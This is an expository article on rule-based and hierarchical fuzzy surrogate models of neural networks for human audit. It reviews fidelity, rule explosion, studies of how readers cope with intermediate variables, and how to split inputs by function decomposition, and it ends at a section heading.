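# Rule-based surrogate models of neural networks for human audit, and the meaning of learned intermediate variables

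## What a rule-based surrogate is and why rules are chained

A rule-based surrogate is a set of IF-THEN rules that imitates a trained neural network, so that a person can inspect the rules instead of the unreadable network. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, name three things that a clinician or regulator wants to know about a prediction model: what it computes, where it is wrong, and whether the unexpected patterns in it are real. Rules are a natural format for answering at least the first of these. But a table with a rule for every combination of inputs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Control engineers worked out one remedy around 1990, which is to split the inputs into small groups, give each group its own small rule table, and pass results from table to table. The results passed between tables are called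 intermediate variables.

### The network and its imitation

A feedforward network, the simplest kind of neural network, turns a list of input numbers into an output through successive layers of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. Layer k computes hₖ = σ(Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ), where h₀ is the input, Wₖ contains the weights, bₖ contains the constants, and σ is the fixed function. Training sets the weights. *Multi-fidelity surrogates for mechanics of composites* (2026) describes a training procedure that minimises a loss, which measures the mismatch between the network's outputs and the target values, and works backwards from the output layer to find how the loss changes with each weight.

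*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) sets out to explain a small network with a layer of 32 units, a layer of 16, and two outputs that decide between two classes. With ten inputs, it would have 914 weights and constants. A person could print all 914 and still not know which patients the network will classify as ill. But once training has ended, the network is a fixed function, and anyone with access to it can feed in an input and record the output.

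A surrogate is a simpler model built to imitate a neural network's answers. Engineers also use the word for a network that replaces a computationally demanding simulation, but here the network is the thing imitated. Craven and Shavlik presented an influential early method, TREPAN, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995). TREPAN replaces the label of every training example with the network's answer and then grows a decision tree, a branching series of tests in which each path from top to bottom amounts to an IF-THEN rule. Because few training examples reach the deeper parts of a tree, TREPAN also generates artificial inputs and queries the network about them, so that it considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing each test.

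### Fidelity is not accuracy

The usual measure of a surrogate S is its fidelity to the network N, the share of test inputs x₁ to x_T on which the two give the same answer, S(xᵢ) = N(xᵢ). Accuracy compares answers with the true labels. Craven and Shavlik measured both on four data sets, and also ran C4.5, a standard program that grows decision trees directly from the data.

| Data set | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of C4.5 tree | Accuracy of surrogate tree | Fidelity of surrogate tree |
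|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Voting records | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On the promoter data, the surrogate tree predicted the correct class more often than it matched the network's prediction. The gap between these two rates can be much larger, and either rate can be the higher one.

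*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) describes a surrogate with high fidelity but poor accuracy. Because the outputs are amounts of money, agreement is a matter of degree, and Eshbaugh measures it with R². This is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared difference between surrogate and network to the variance of the network's outputs, so a value of 1 means perfect imitation. On a data set of medical insurance costs, a linear formula fitted to a network's predictions reproduced them with an R² of 0.92. Against the actual costs, the same formula reached only 0.67, while the network reached 0.87. A linear formula fitted directly to the costs reached 0.78, so it was a better simple predictor than the one fitted to the network.

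The opposite case, in which the surrogate is more accurate than the network, matters more for an audit. Kodavanti and colleagues trained a network on the middle 80% of a breast cancer data set and evolved rules to match its outputs. On the remaining cases, which had extreme values, the network was right 75.9% of the time and the rules 90.9%. They take this as a sign that the rules captured general principles, which may be true, but it also means that the rules and the network gave different answers on at least 15% of those cases. An auditor who relied on the rules would have overestimated how well the network handles unusual patients. A surrogate made for inspection should reproduce the network's mistakes, which a model trained directly on the data is not designed to do.

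A faithful description of a network does not establish facts about the world. Liu and Yang used a language model to describe clinical models trained on data from a stroke trial and list the unexpected relationships in them. Of the 601 relationships it listed, 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of variables.

A single fidelity score can also be misleadingly high. If a network classifies 95 of 100 patients as healthy, a surrogate that classifies every patient as healthy scores 95%. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists computing fidelity separately for each class as one remedy. A score measured on a sample also doesn't establish that the surrogate matches the network on other inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a stricter standard, agreement on every possible input. Emine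 and colleagues met this standard for ensembles of decision trees, not neural networks, by repeatedly searching for an input on which the small and large models disagreed and adding it as a constraint.

### A small fuzzy rule table

Rules need categories, but if the categories have sharp borders, a temperature change of a tenth of a degree can move a case from one rule to another. Fuzzy sets, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in the 1960s, avoid this by making the transition between categories gradual. A fuzzy set is a label such as "low" that a value can satisfy to any degree between 0 and 1.

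Hüllermeier (2017), in *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems*, quotes eight rules in which a textile expert describes how the colour yield of dyed polyester depends on temperature, time and dye concentration. Four of them cover short dyeing times at low and high temperatures:

| | Concentration low | Concentration high |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature low | yield very low | yield low |
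| Temperature high | yield medium | yield very high |

The first cell is the rule IF temperature is low AND concentration is low (and time is low) THEN yield is very low. To calculate a yield from the table, someone has to assign numbers to the words. Suppose the degree to which temperature is "high" rises linearly from 0 at 100 °C to 1 at 130 °C, and the degree to which it is "low" is one minus that. Suppose the degrees for concentration are defined the same way between 0% and 4%, and the four yield labels stand for 0 (very low), 10 (low), 20 (medium) and 40 (very high).

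A bath at 124 °C with 1% dye then has a temperature that is high to degree 0.8 and low to degree 0.2, and a concentration that is high to degree 0.25 and low to degree 0.75. Each rule applies with a strength equal to the product of its two degrees:

- low temperature, low concentration: 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15
- low temperature, high concentration: 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05
- high temperature, low concentration: 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60
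- high temperature, high concentration: 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20

The output is the average of the four yields, weighted by these strengths: (0.15 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 + 0.60 × 20 + 0.20 × 40) / 1.00 = 20.5. The output for this bath is slightly more than a medium yield, mostly because of the rule with strength 0.60. *Heuristic Design of Fuzzy Inference Systems* (Ojha, Abraham and Snášel, 2019) gives the general form as Ŷ = ΣBᵢFᵢ / ΣFᵢ, where Fᵢ is the strength of rule i and Bᵢ is its conclusion. This last step, which combines several partly applicable rules into one number, is called defuzzification.

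A rule's conclusion need not be a constant. In the Takagi–Sugeno form, which *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (2026) sets out, each rule may end in a linear formula of the inputs. In the older Mamdani form, it ends in another fuzzy set. Ojha and colleagues judge Mamdani rules easier to interpret and Takagi–Sugeno rules better at approximation. Linear conclusions give the reader more to interpret. Nine such rules on two inputs have 27 extra coefficients, which are not included in a count of rules.

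### Counting the rules

A flat rule system is a single table whose rules may use all the inputs at once. If each of n inputs can take any of m labels, there are mⁿ combinations of labels, and a complete table has one rule for each. Fuzzy logic researchers call this exponential growth "rule explosion".

The table is so large because it covers every combination, and people who write rules by hand tend to leave gaps. The labels in the textile expert's eight rules allow 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. Three of these have no rule, and one (medium temperature, short time and high concentration) has two rules with different conclusions. A flat rule set can therefore have far fewer than mⁿ rules if it leaves variables out of its rules or uses a default answer for combinations without a rule. When Kodavanti and colleagues rewarded brevity as well as agreement with the network, their flat rule sets averaged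 between 1.5 and 13.9 conditions in total on three medical data sets.

A chained rule system keeps its tables small and complete. The first table takes two inputs, and each later table takes one new input and the output of the table before it, so n inputs need n − 1 tables. If every input and intermediate variable has m labels, each table has m² rules and the whole chain has (n − 1)m².

For four inputs with three labels each, Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Capturing Interpretability of Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems*, work out 3⁴ = 81 rules for the flat system and 3 × 3² = 27 for the chain. The rules themselves are shorter too. Each of the 81 has four conditions and each of the 27 has two, so the reader faces 54 conditions in place of 324. With three labels throughout, the counts run as follows:

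| Inputs | Flat system (3ⁿ rules) | Chain of two-input tables (9(n − 1) rules) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 27 | 18 |
| 4 | 81 | 27 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 81 |
| 25 | 847,288,609,443 | 216 |

A chain with ten inputs thus has as many rules as a flat system with four. The last row uses 25 inputs, the number in Liu and Yang's stroke models. Many of those inputs are yes-or-no variables, but even if every input had only two labels, a flat system would need 33,554,432 rules, while a chain would need 96.

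The formula for the chain applies when m labels are enough for each intermediate variable. If each needs k labels, the number of rules becomes m² + (n − 2)km, and a large k can cancel the reduction.

*Descriptive evaluation of students using fuzzy approximate reasoning* (2019) gives the general construction of a chain, in which each table takes any number of new inputs plus the previous output, and notes that two inputs per table yield the fewest rules. However, two-input tables also create the most intermediate variables for the reader to interpret. For example, with five inputs and three labels per variable, two-input tables need 4 × 9 = 36 rules and three intermediate variables, while three-input tables need 2 × 27 = 54 rules but only one intermediate variable.

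### Serial and parallel chains, and where they came from

In the serial chain described so far, x₁ and x₂ produce y₁, then y₁ and x₃ produce y₂, then y₂ and x₄ produce the output. In a parallel arrangement, x₁ and x₂ produce y₁, x₃ and x₄ produce y₂, and a final table combines y₁ and y₂ to produce the output. Both use three tables and the same number of rules, but the serial arrangement has three layers and the parallel one has two. This difference grows with the number of inputs. With eight inputs, x₁ passes through seven tables in a serial chain and three in a balanced parallel one.

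Either way, the tables are nested like functions, with one table's output used as an input to another. Hüllermeier writes the simplest case as f(x, y, z) = g(x, h(y, z)). If f can be split this way, g and h each become a two-input rule table.

The idea of chaining rules came from control engineering. Most fuzzy controllers of the time used two signals, the gap between a machine's desired and actual output and the change in that gap. *On Structuring the Rules of a Fuzzy Controller*, by Zhou and Raju, points out that in a large plant these signals carry only part of the available information, but a controller that uses more variables needs exponentially more rules and becomes complex and expensive to build. In "Hierarchical fuzzy control", a 1991 article in the *International Journal of Control*, Raju, Zhou and Kisner had addressed this problem with a hierarchy of rule sets whose total size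 grows only linearly with the number of variables. A related conference paper, *Fuzzy logic controller to a steam generator feedwater flow*, applied the scheme to the water supply of a steam generator.

Zhou and Raju later proposed a parallel version, in which local controllers handle parts of the plant and a coordinator accounts for the interactions between them. Its advantage is that all the tables on one level can run at once. The advantage they see in the 1991 structure is that an engineer can add a variable without changing the existing rules. These reasons for chaining rules concern computation and convenience. Others later claimed that chains are also easier to read, but Razak and colleagues still call the effect of a hierarchy on interpretability an open question. Hüllermeier is more doubtful and sees a risk that hierarchy makes fuzzy systems even harder to interpret.

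None of these controllers imitated a neural network, so they don't show whether a chain of small tables can imitate a trained network and stay small enough for a person to read in an audit. Results with other surrogates suggest caution. Liu and Yang's surrogates, which were sums of simple terms rather than rule tables, had a median of 128 terms. Of the four kinds of model they imitated, they fit neural networks least closely, with a mean R² of 0.941.

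Chaining rules may not save the reader work when nobody has named the intermediate variables. A table that adds up wages and benefits outputs family income, which a reader already understands and can check against a payslip. An algorithm that has split up a network's inputs outputs a number called y₁. To find out what "y₁ is high" means, the reader may have to go back through the tables that produced it and work out which combinations of inputs make it high, which is the work chaining was supposed to make unnecessary.

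## Setting a size that an auditor can read

How much of a rule system an auditor has to read depends on the task. The auditor may want to predict the output for one case, explain one decision to the person it affects, check a general property (for example, that higher blood pressure never lowers the predicted risk), or find a fault. A few rules are enough to predict one output, but a fault could be in any rule in the system, so the number of rules is a poor guide to how much work an auditor will have.

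### What to count for each job

To predict an output, a reader needs only the rules that apply to the case, so size should be measured by the number of conditions the reader must check to reach the answer. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) reports a study with 1,000 participants that used a similar measure, the number of operations needed to compute a model's output for one input. As this number rose, participants became less accurate at predicting the output and at working out how it would change after a small change to the input.

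Explaining a decision involves the same rules, plus those that would have applied if an input had been different. The person receiving the explanation also has to understand every term, so the number of intermediate variables without a familiar name matters most here.

Checking a general property means reading every rule that could affect it, and a chain of tables can make this quick. If the first table's output never falls as x₁ rises, and each later table's output never falls as the intermediate variable it receives rises, then the final output never falls as x₁ rises. The reader can check this without knowing what any intermediate variable means. But if one table's output does fall somewhere as that input rises, the reader has to find out which inputs lead to that part of the table.

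The reader may have to read the whole system to find a fault, so the total number of conditions matters. Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera (2011), in *Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems*, consider this total a more complete measure than the number of rules because it also reflects the rules' length. They also list the number of rules that apply at the same time. Neither measure captures whether the reader knows what a table should contain, and nobody has expectations about y₁ to check a table against.

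These measures can point in different directions. With ten inputs and three labels per variable, a flat rule system and a serial chain of two-input tables compare as follows:

| | Flat system | Serial chain |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 59,049 | 81 |
| Conditions per rule | 10 | 2 |
| Total conditions | 590,490 | 162 |
| Conditions behind one answer, with sharp labels | 10 | 18 |
| Rules that apply to one case, with fuzzy labels | up to 1,024 | up to 36 |
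| New terms to learn | 0 | 8 |

The row for fuzzy labels assumes that a value satisfies at most two labels at once and that each table passes on a single number. The chain is far smaller overall, but with sharp labels its answer depends on more conditions, and the reader has eight new terms to learn.

### Tables, trees and the depth of a question

The format of the rules also affects how well people can use them. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, binary decision trees, ordinary IF-THEN rules and oblique rules, whose conditions combine several inputs in a formula. Participants classified cases, checked whether a statement was consistent with a model, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were faster, more accurate and more confident with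 tables than with the other formats. Their speed, accuracy and confidence all fell with larger models.

This is encouraging for chains, which consist of small tables. But the participants were business students with no experience of any of the formats. Also, exactly one row of each decision table applied to each case, whereas in a fuzzy table several rows apply at once and the reader has to average their conclusions, as in the dyeing example, where four rules contributed to one yield.

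Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, tested how the shape of a decision tree affects its readers. Their trees sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds, and had at most 11 leaves (end points). Of the 69 data-mining researchers, other IT specialists and students who took part, 52 completed all 98 questions. The share of correct answers varied with the task:

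- 97.6% when they classified an animal;
- 96.0% when they checked whether the tree agreed with a general statement about a class;
- 87.7% when they worked out which attributes would have to change for the animal to end up in a different class;
- 72.8% when they looked for an unusual property within a class, such as birds that do not fly.

Of these tasks, looking for an unusual property is the closest to looking for a fault. Experience also mattered most in this task, with data-mining experts getting 89% right and students 64%. A size limit based on how well students classify cases would therefore be too high for an auditor searching for faults.

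Difficulty depended most on how far down the tree a person had to read to answer the question. When readers classified animals, deeper questions took significantly longer to answer in 13 of 18 comparisons between otherwise similar trees. If the same holds for chains, the number of tables between an input and the output should have its own limit, which a parallel chain can meet more easily than a serial one.

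### The cost of a new term

Two experiments by overlapping teams measured how much effort it takes a reader to learn an intermediate term. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) told participants that a machine learning system had identified which foods or medicines suited various aliens. They used aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants saw a set of rules, some facts about an alien and a recommendation, and judged whether the recommendation followed from the rules.

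In some of the rule sets, one rule defined a term that a later rule used. For example, an alien that was coughing or checking the news counted as "windy", and a later rule used "windy" to choose the food. The alternative version put "coughing or checking the news" directly in the later rule. The researchers expected the version with "windy" to be faster because its rules were shorter.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, repeated the design with two further tasks: predicting a suitable recommendation, and deciding whether a changed fact would alter the answer. Both teams varied the number of lines from 2 to 10 and the number of intermediate concepts from 1 to 5. They estimated the following changes in answering time, where each range covers the food and medicine versions:

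| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.3 to 3.8 s | +1.0 to 1.2 s |
| One more term in each conclusion | +1.3 to 1.7 s | +1.6 to 2.4 s |
| One more repetition of the inputs | +2.1 to 2.4 s | +0.9 to 1.9 s |
| One more intermediate concept | +4.6 to 8.4 s | +5.9 to 6.0 s |
| Concepts spelled out instead of named | −11.8 to −15.3 s | −7.9 to −13.0 s |

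Contrary to expectation, people were faster when the rules spelled the concepts out, even though this made the lines longer. Part of the reason is that each definition takes up a line, so the versions with named concepts had three more lines on average. At the rates in the table, three lines account for most of the difference Narayanan and colleagues found, but less than half of the difference Lage and colleagues found. The rest may come from the effort of finding a definition and carrying its result to another rule.

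The extra complexity mostly made participants slower, not less accurate. In the later experiment, where participants were told to put accuracy before speed, none of the changes to the rules had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. But participants took longer and made more errors on questions about a changed fact than on predictions. They were also a select group, since only 367 of the 900 people whom Lage and colleagues recruited remained in the analysis, and nearly all of the others had failed the practice questions.

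The names in these experiments matter for a chained surrogate. "Windy" is an ordinary word, but participants had to look up an arbitrary definition of it, so it was more like a learned feature than a named quantity such as family income. The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory, and that an item can be a group of smaller ones. Lage and colleagues illustrate this with the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA because the reader already knows the three agencies. They also cite an experiment by Schmid and colleagues in which intermediate terms that people could recognise sometimes made logic programs faster to work through. Lage and colleagues leave open whether familiarity would have removed the burden of new terms in their own experiment.

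These experiments give a reason to count unfamiliar intermediate variables separately from rules, and to give each one more weight than an extra line. They do not mean that a flat rule system is better. Each named concept in the later experiment appeared only twice in the rules, so spelling it out took little space. In a chain with three labels per variable, an intermediate variable appears in all nine rules of the next table, and flattening (rewriting the rules in terms of the original inputs) can produce thousands of rules.

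### Readable models and missed mistakes

A person who can predict a model's outputs may still fail to notice when they are wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear formula. The formula used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or didn't. Every version gave the same predictions for the test apartments, so only the presentation differed.

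In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula predicted its output best. They did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw only the outputs of the eight-feature version, although doing so would have improved their estimates. The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States, gave the same results.

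Too much information seems to have distracted people from the unusual apartments. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out that certain apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared. People also made the largest errors in predicting the model's output when they saw the version with eight visible coefficients.

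The participants were members of the public pricing apartments with a linear formula, so the result may not carry over to auditors looking for faults in a rule table. Even so, it undermines a common argument for small surrogates, that a person who can work through a model will also see where it goes wrong. Whether people can find a surrogate's faults should be tested separately. The audit procedure also matters, as well as the surrogate's size. An auditor should write down the expected output for a case before looking at the surrogate's, and should be given a list of unusual cases to examine.

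### What fuzzy-systems researchers preferred

The experiments so far did not use chained fuzzy tables. Razak and colleagues used them, but they asked people which system seemed more interpretable and did not test whether anyone could use the systems. Their systems were also not surrogates of neural networks.

In their first experiment, 25 researchers at a fuzzy-systems conference in Naples in 2017 ranked three versions of a classifier that identifies iris species from sepal and petal length and width. Each version was on a sheet of A4 paper with its diagram, fuzzy sets and complete rules. The researchers ranked one set of versions with two labels per variable and another with three. They could give equal ranks, so the percentages for each set add up to more than 100.

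| Version | Rules | Total conditions | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels, flat | 16 | 64 | 20% | 2.3 |
| Two labels, parallel | 12 | 24 | 76% | 1.3 |
| Two labels, serial | 12 | 24 | 8% | 2.5 |
| Three labels, flat | 81 | 324 | 20% | 2.4 |
| Three labels, parallel | 27 | 54 | 72% | 1.4 |
| Three labels, serial | 27 | 54 | 16% | 2.2 |

The serial and parallel versions have the same number of rules and conditions, so size can't explain why the parallel one did so much better. With two labels, the serial chain ranked no better than the flat system, and with three labels it ranked only slightly better despite having a third as many rules. Several participants said they found it intuitive to deal with sepals and petals separately, as the parallel version does, so Razak and colleagues attribute the preference to the natural structure of the flower and not to parallel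 chains in general. But the parallel version also has fewer layers, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The second experiment used a crane controller with six inputs, whose variables have less obvious meanings. Forty people compared 12 versions in 20 pairs and saw only the diagrams and the structure of the rules. Version A was a single table, and version B was a chain of two tables. The published scores are consistent with three labels per variable, which would give A 729 rules and B 252. Even so, 21 people chose A, 11 chose B, and 8 considered them equal.

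The other pairs show no consistent preference for fewer rules either. On the same assumption about labels, 14 of the 20 pairs differ in their number of rules, and the version with fewer rules received more votes in seven of them and fewer in the other seven. The arrangement of the tables seemed to matter more in some cases. Versions G and H would each have 63 rules in three tables, but H won by 26 votes to 6. In H, two three-input tables feed a final two-input table.

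### An index that ignores the number of tables

Razak and colleagues wanted a formula to predict such judgements. They score each table with an existing index for flat fuzzy systems, average the scores within each layer, and take a weighted average across layers. One of the indices they use, by Detlef Nauck, divides the number of output labels by the total number of conditions and multiplies the result by two factors that both equal 1 when every input has two well-spaced labels.

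A table's score is its number of output labels divided by its number of conditions, and a higher score means more interpretable. In the parallel iris classifier with two labels, each of the first two tables has 2 output labels and 8 conditions, so it scores 2/8 = 0.25. The last table distinguishes three species and scores 3/8 = 0.375. Weighting the first layer by 2/3 and the second by 1/3 gives the whole system a score of (2/3 × 0.25) + (1/3 × 0.375) = 0.292. The serial version scores 0.271 and the flat one scores 3/64 = 0.047.

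The index can't serve as a size limit for a surrogate because its weights add up to 1, which makes it an average. A chain of 100 identical tables gets the same score as one of them, however many intermediate variables the reader has to learn. The index also doesn't depend on whether those variables mean anything.

*Interpretability Indices for Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems*, an earlier paper by Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues, had noted that the index needed checking against the judgement of real users. The crane experiment did this. The original index scored B above A, against the majority, and over all 20 pairs it matched the answers of an average of 14 of the 40 participants. The best version, which gives later layers more weight, matched 17. Choosing at random among the three answers would have matched about 13, and always giving the most popular answer would have matched 20. The researchers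 picked the best version using the same votes, so it might do worse with new participants. *Towards designing and measuring interpretable hierarchical fuzzy systems* (Razak, 2020) later added a measure of complexity that accounts for the structure of the chain, along with five design guidelines.

### Fixing the limit before building

Since no formula can supply the limit, the builder has to test readers. This is possible before the surrogate exists, because the test can use rules written by hand, as Lage and colleagues did to imitate the output of machine learning systems. It is also better to do it then, because someone who already has a faithful but long surrogate will be tempted to call it readable. The following procedure is one way to do it:

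1. Write down which of the four jobs the auditor will do, how much time is available, and what success rate is acceptable.
2. Write practice chains of several sizes, for example with three, six and nine tables, using the same format and number of labels as the planned surrogate. If an algorithm will choose the intermediate variables, call them y₁ and y₂ in the practice chains too, because familiar names would make the test too easy.
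3. Have people with the auditor's background do the actual job. For fault-finding, plant faults by swapping conclusions in some of the tables, and include chains without faults to count false alarms.
4. Take the largest size at which readers reach the required success rate in the available time. Record it as separate limits on total conditions, on the number of tables between any input and the output, and on intermediate variables without a familiar name.

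The test needs enough planted faults to give a useful estimate of the detection rate. If readers find all of 14 faults, and the faults are independent, the builder can be 95% confident that the detection rate is at least 80%. Finding all of 10 would support a rate of only 74%. If no surrogate within the limits matches the network closely enough, the builder should report that rather than raise the limits.

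Without such a test, a builder can only stay within the small sizes that researchers have tried: 10 lines of rules, 5 new terms, or a tree with 11 leaves. A chain for four inputs with three labels already has 27 rules. People may be able to handle more than the largest sizes tested, since Lage and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy at 10 lines. Estimates of the time per line also differ by a factor of three between two experiments with nearly the same design. Any fixed limit, such as "at most 50 rules", would therefore be a guess.

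## Choosing how to split the inputs, and recognising when no small chain exists

After setting a size limit, the builder has to decide which inputs go into the same table. One split may need a few dozen rules while another needs more than the flat table, and many functions have no good split. Function decomposition, which Ashenhurst (1952) and Curtis (1962) developed for designing digital circuits, measures a split before anyone writes a rule. *Machine Learning by Function Decomposition* (Zupan, Bohanec and colleagues, 1997) describes HINT, a program that adapts the method to learning from examples. HINT modelled data sets rather than neural networks, but the same measurement works for any function whose outputs a person can look up, including a trained network.

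### Measuring one split

The aim is to replace a function y = F(X) with two smaller functions, G and H, such that y = G(A, H(B)), where A and B partition the inputs X. H maps the inputs in B to an intermediate variable c, and G combines c with the inputs in A. The size of G depends on how many values c must take.

Zupan and colleagues illustrate the calculation with three inputs. x₁ and x₂ can be low, medium or high, and x₃ can be low or high. This gives 18 combinations, and the output is known for 11 of them. To test whether x₂ and x₃ can share a table, the builder writes the known outputs in a partition matrix, with a row for each value of x₁ and a column for each combination of x₂ and x₃:

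| | x₂ low, x₃ low | x₂ low, x₃ high | x₂ medium, x₃ low | x₂ medium, x₃ high | x₂ high, x₃ low | x₂ high, x₃ high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ low | low | low | low | medium | low | high |
| x₁ medium | – | – | medium | – | medium | high |
| x₁ high | high | – | – | – | high | – |
| Value of c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Two columns are compatible if no row gives them different outputs. Columns that are all compatible with each other can share a value of c, because G never has to produce different outputs for them in the same row. Here the top row makes the fourth and sixth columns incompatible with each other and with every other column. The remaining four are all compatible with each other, so c needs three values.

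For a larger matrix, the builder can draw a graph with a dot for each column and a line between each incompatible pair, then colour the dots so that no line joins two of the same colour. Each colour becomes one value of c. The smallest possible number of colours is the column multiplicity of the split. Zupan (1997), in *Machine Learning Based on Function Decomposition*, proves that c needs at least this many values. With fewer, two incompatible columns would share a value, and in some row G would have to give two different outputs for the same inputs.

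The colouring is difficult only when the matrix has gaps. In a complete matrix, compatible columns are identical, so the column multiplicity is the number of different columns. With gaps, a column with few entries can agree with two others that disagree with each other. Finding the best colouring can then take too long, so HINT uses a quick method that starts with the columns with the most conflicts and may use more colours than necessary.

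The matrix also yields the two tables. If the values 1, 2 and 3 mean low, medium and high, then c is the smaller of x₂ and x₃, and y is the larger of x₁ and c. The 11 known outputs therefore fit the formula y = MAX(x₁, MIN(x₂, x₃)). The other two splits need more values, and Zupan and colleagues found their tables harder to interpret:

| Inputs in the first table | Values of c | Rows in the two complete tables | Bits |
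|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ and x₃ | 3 | 6 + 9 = 15 | 20.8 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 4 | 6 + 12 = 18 | 25.0 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 5 | 9 + 10 = 19 | 28.6 |
| No split | – | 18 | 28.5 |

The last column gives the number of bits needed to specify the tables. A table with r rows and v possible outputs can express vʳ different functions, so specifying one takes r × log₂ v bits. For the first table of a split, Zupan subtracts a little because the names of c's values are arbitrary. HINT splits a table only if the two new tables together need fewer bits than the old one, so it would reject the split that puts x₁ and x₂ together. If no group of inputs passes this test, HINT leaves the table whole.

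The same merging works for fuzzy rules. Vlček (2005), in *Generating Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems*, starts from a flat system of eight rules for y = x₁(1 − x₂) + x₃, with two labels per input. Moving x₁ and x₂ to their own table creates four intermediate labels, one for each combination, and raises the total to 12 rules. Three of the four labels lead to the same conclusion as each other for every value of x₃, so Vlček merges them. This leaves two intermediate labels and eight rules, as many as in the flat system, but with 16 conditions instead of 24.

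Vlček's chain gives exactly the same outputs as the flat system because the first table passes on the degree to which each intermediate label applies. A chain that passes on a single averaged number, as in the earlier examples, loses this guarantee. *Hierarchical fuzzy relational models* (Campello and Amaral, 2006) describes another kind of chain that has an exactly equivalent flat model. But exactness doesn't give the labels a meaning. Vlček calls their interpretation an open problem and leaves it to experts to decide whether a label means "small" or "big".

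### Good and bad splits of the same function

Parity is the most favourable case for a chain. The output is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Changing any single input changes the output, so every flat rule must include all the inputs, and a flat system for 10 bits needs 1,024 rules with ten conditions each. A chain only has to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. This takes nine tables of four rows each, or 36 rows in total, regardless of the order of the inputs.

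For other functions, the number of values an intermediate variable needs depends heavily on the grouping. Suppose the eight inputs are the bits of two 4-bit numbers, and the output indicates whether the numbers are equal. A natural grouping puts the four bits of each number together. Each of the 16 possible first numbers equals a different second number, so all 16 columns of the partition matrix differ, and the intermediate variable needs 16 values and only copies the first number. If the builder instead pairs the corresponding bits of the two numbers, the intermediate variable for each pair needs only two values, same or different.

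| Way of testing whether two 4-bit numbers are equal | Rows | Most values on an intermediate variable |
|---|---|---|
| Flat table | 256 | – |
| One table for the first number, then one that compares it with the second | 16 + 256 = 272 | 16 |
| Serial chain that reads the first number, then the second | 94 | 16 |
| Serial chain that takes a bit from each number in turn | 34 | 3 |
| Parallel chain that compares matching bits | 28 | 2 |

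*An Exploratory Study of Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems Approach in Recommendation System* (2020) states that a chain never has more rules than the equivalent flat system. The usual formula for chains implies this, but the chain with 272 rows is a counterexample because its intermediate variable needs more labels than the inputs have.

Sums fall between these extremes, and they matter because every unit in a neural network adds up weighted inputs. Suppose ten inputs can each be 0, 1 or 2, and the output is their exact total. After k inputs, the running total has 2k + 1 possible values, so the intermediate variables grow from 5 values to 19. The serial chain has 297 rows, far fewer than the 59,049 in the flat table but more than three times the 81 that the formula gives. Unequal weights can remove most of this saving. With weights of 1, 3 and 9, three such inputs produce 27 different totals, one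 for every combination. If the final answer depends only on whether the total exceeds a threshold, many of the totals may be interchangeable, and the partition matrix shows which ones.

### Most tables have no small chain

Counting the possible tables shows how unusual a good split is. Consider four inputs and a chain of three tables, where every variable has three labels. Each table in the chain has 9 cells, so there are 3²⁷ ways to fill in the chain, about 7.6 × 10¹². A flat table for the same inputs has 81 cells, so there are 3⁸¹ ways to fill it in, about 4.4 × 10³⁸. A fixed chain can therefore express at most one in every 5.8 × 10²⁵ flat tables. The true share is smaller because renaming the values of an intermediate variable changes the chain without changing the function.

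Trying other arrangements hardly helps. Four inputs can be connected through two-input tables in only 15 ways (12 serial and three parallel), so trying them all multiplies the number of possible functions by at most 15. Accepting some errors doesn't help much either. Even if the chain may be wrong in 8 of the 81 cells (a fidelity of about 90%), a chain with a fixed arrangement can match fewer than one in six trillion tables. In a table filled at random, the intermediate variable for any given pair of inputs has at least a 99.8% chance of needing all nine values.

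Unlike a table filled at random, a trained network has learned from data with regularities, and a chain may be able to use some of them. The count means only that a builder cannot assume a small chain exists, whatever algorithm searches for it.

### What has to grow in the approximation theorems

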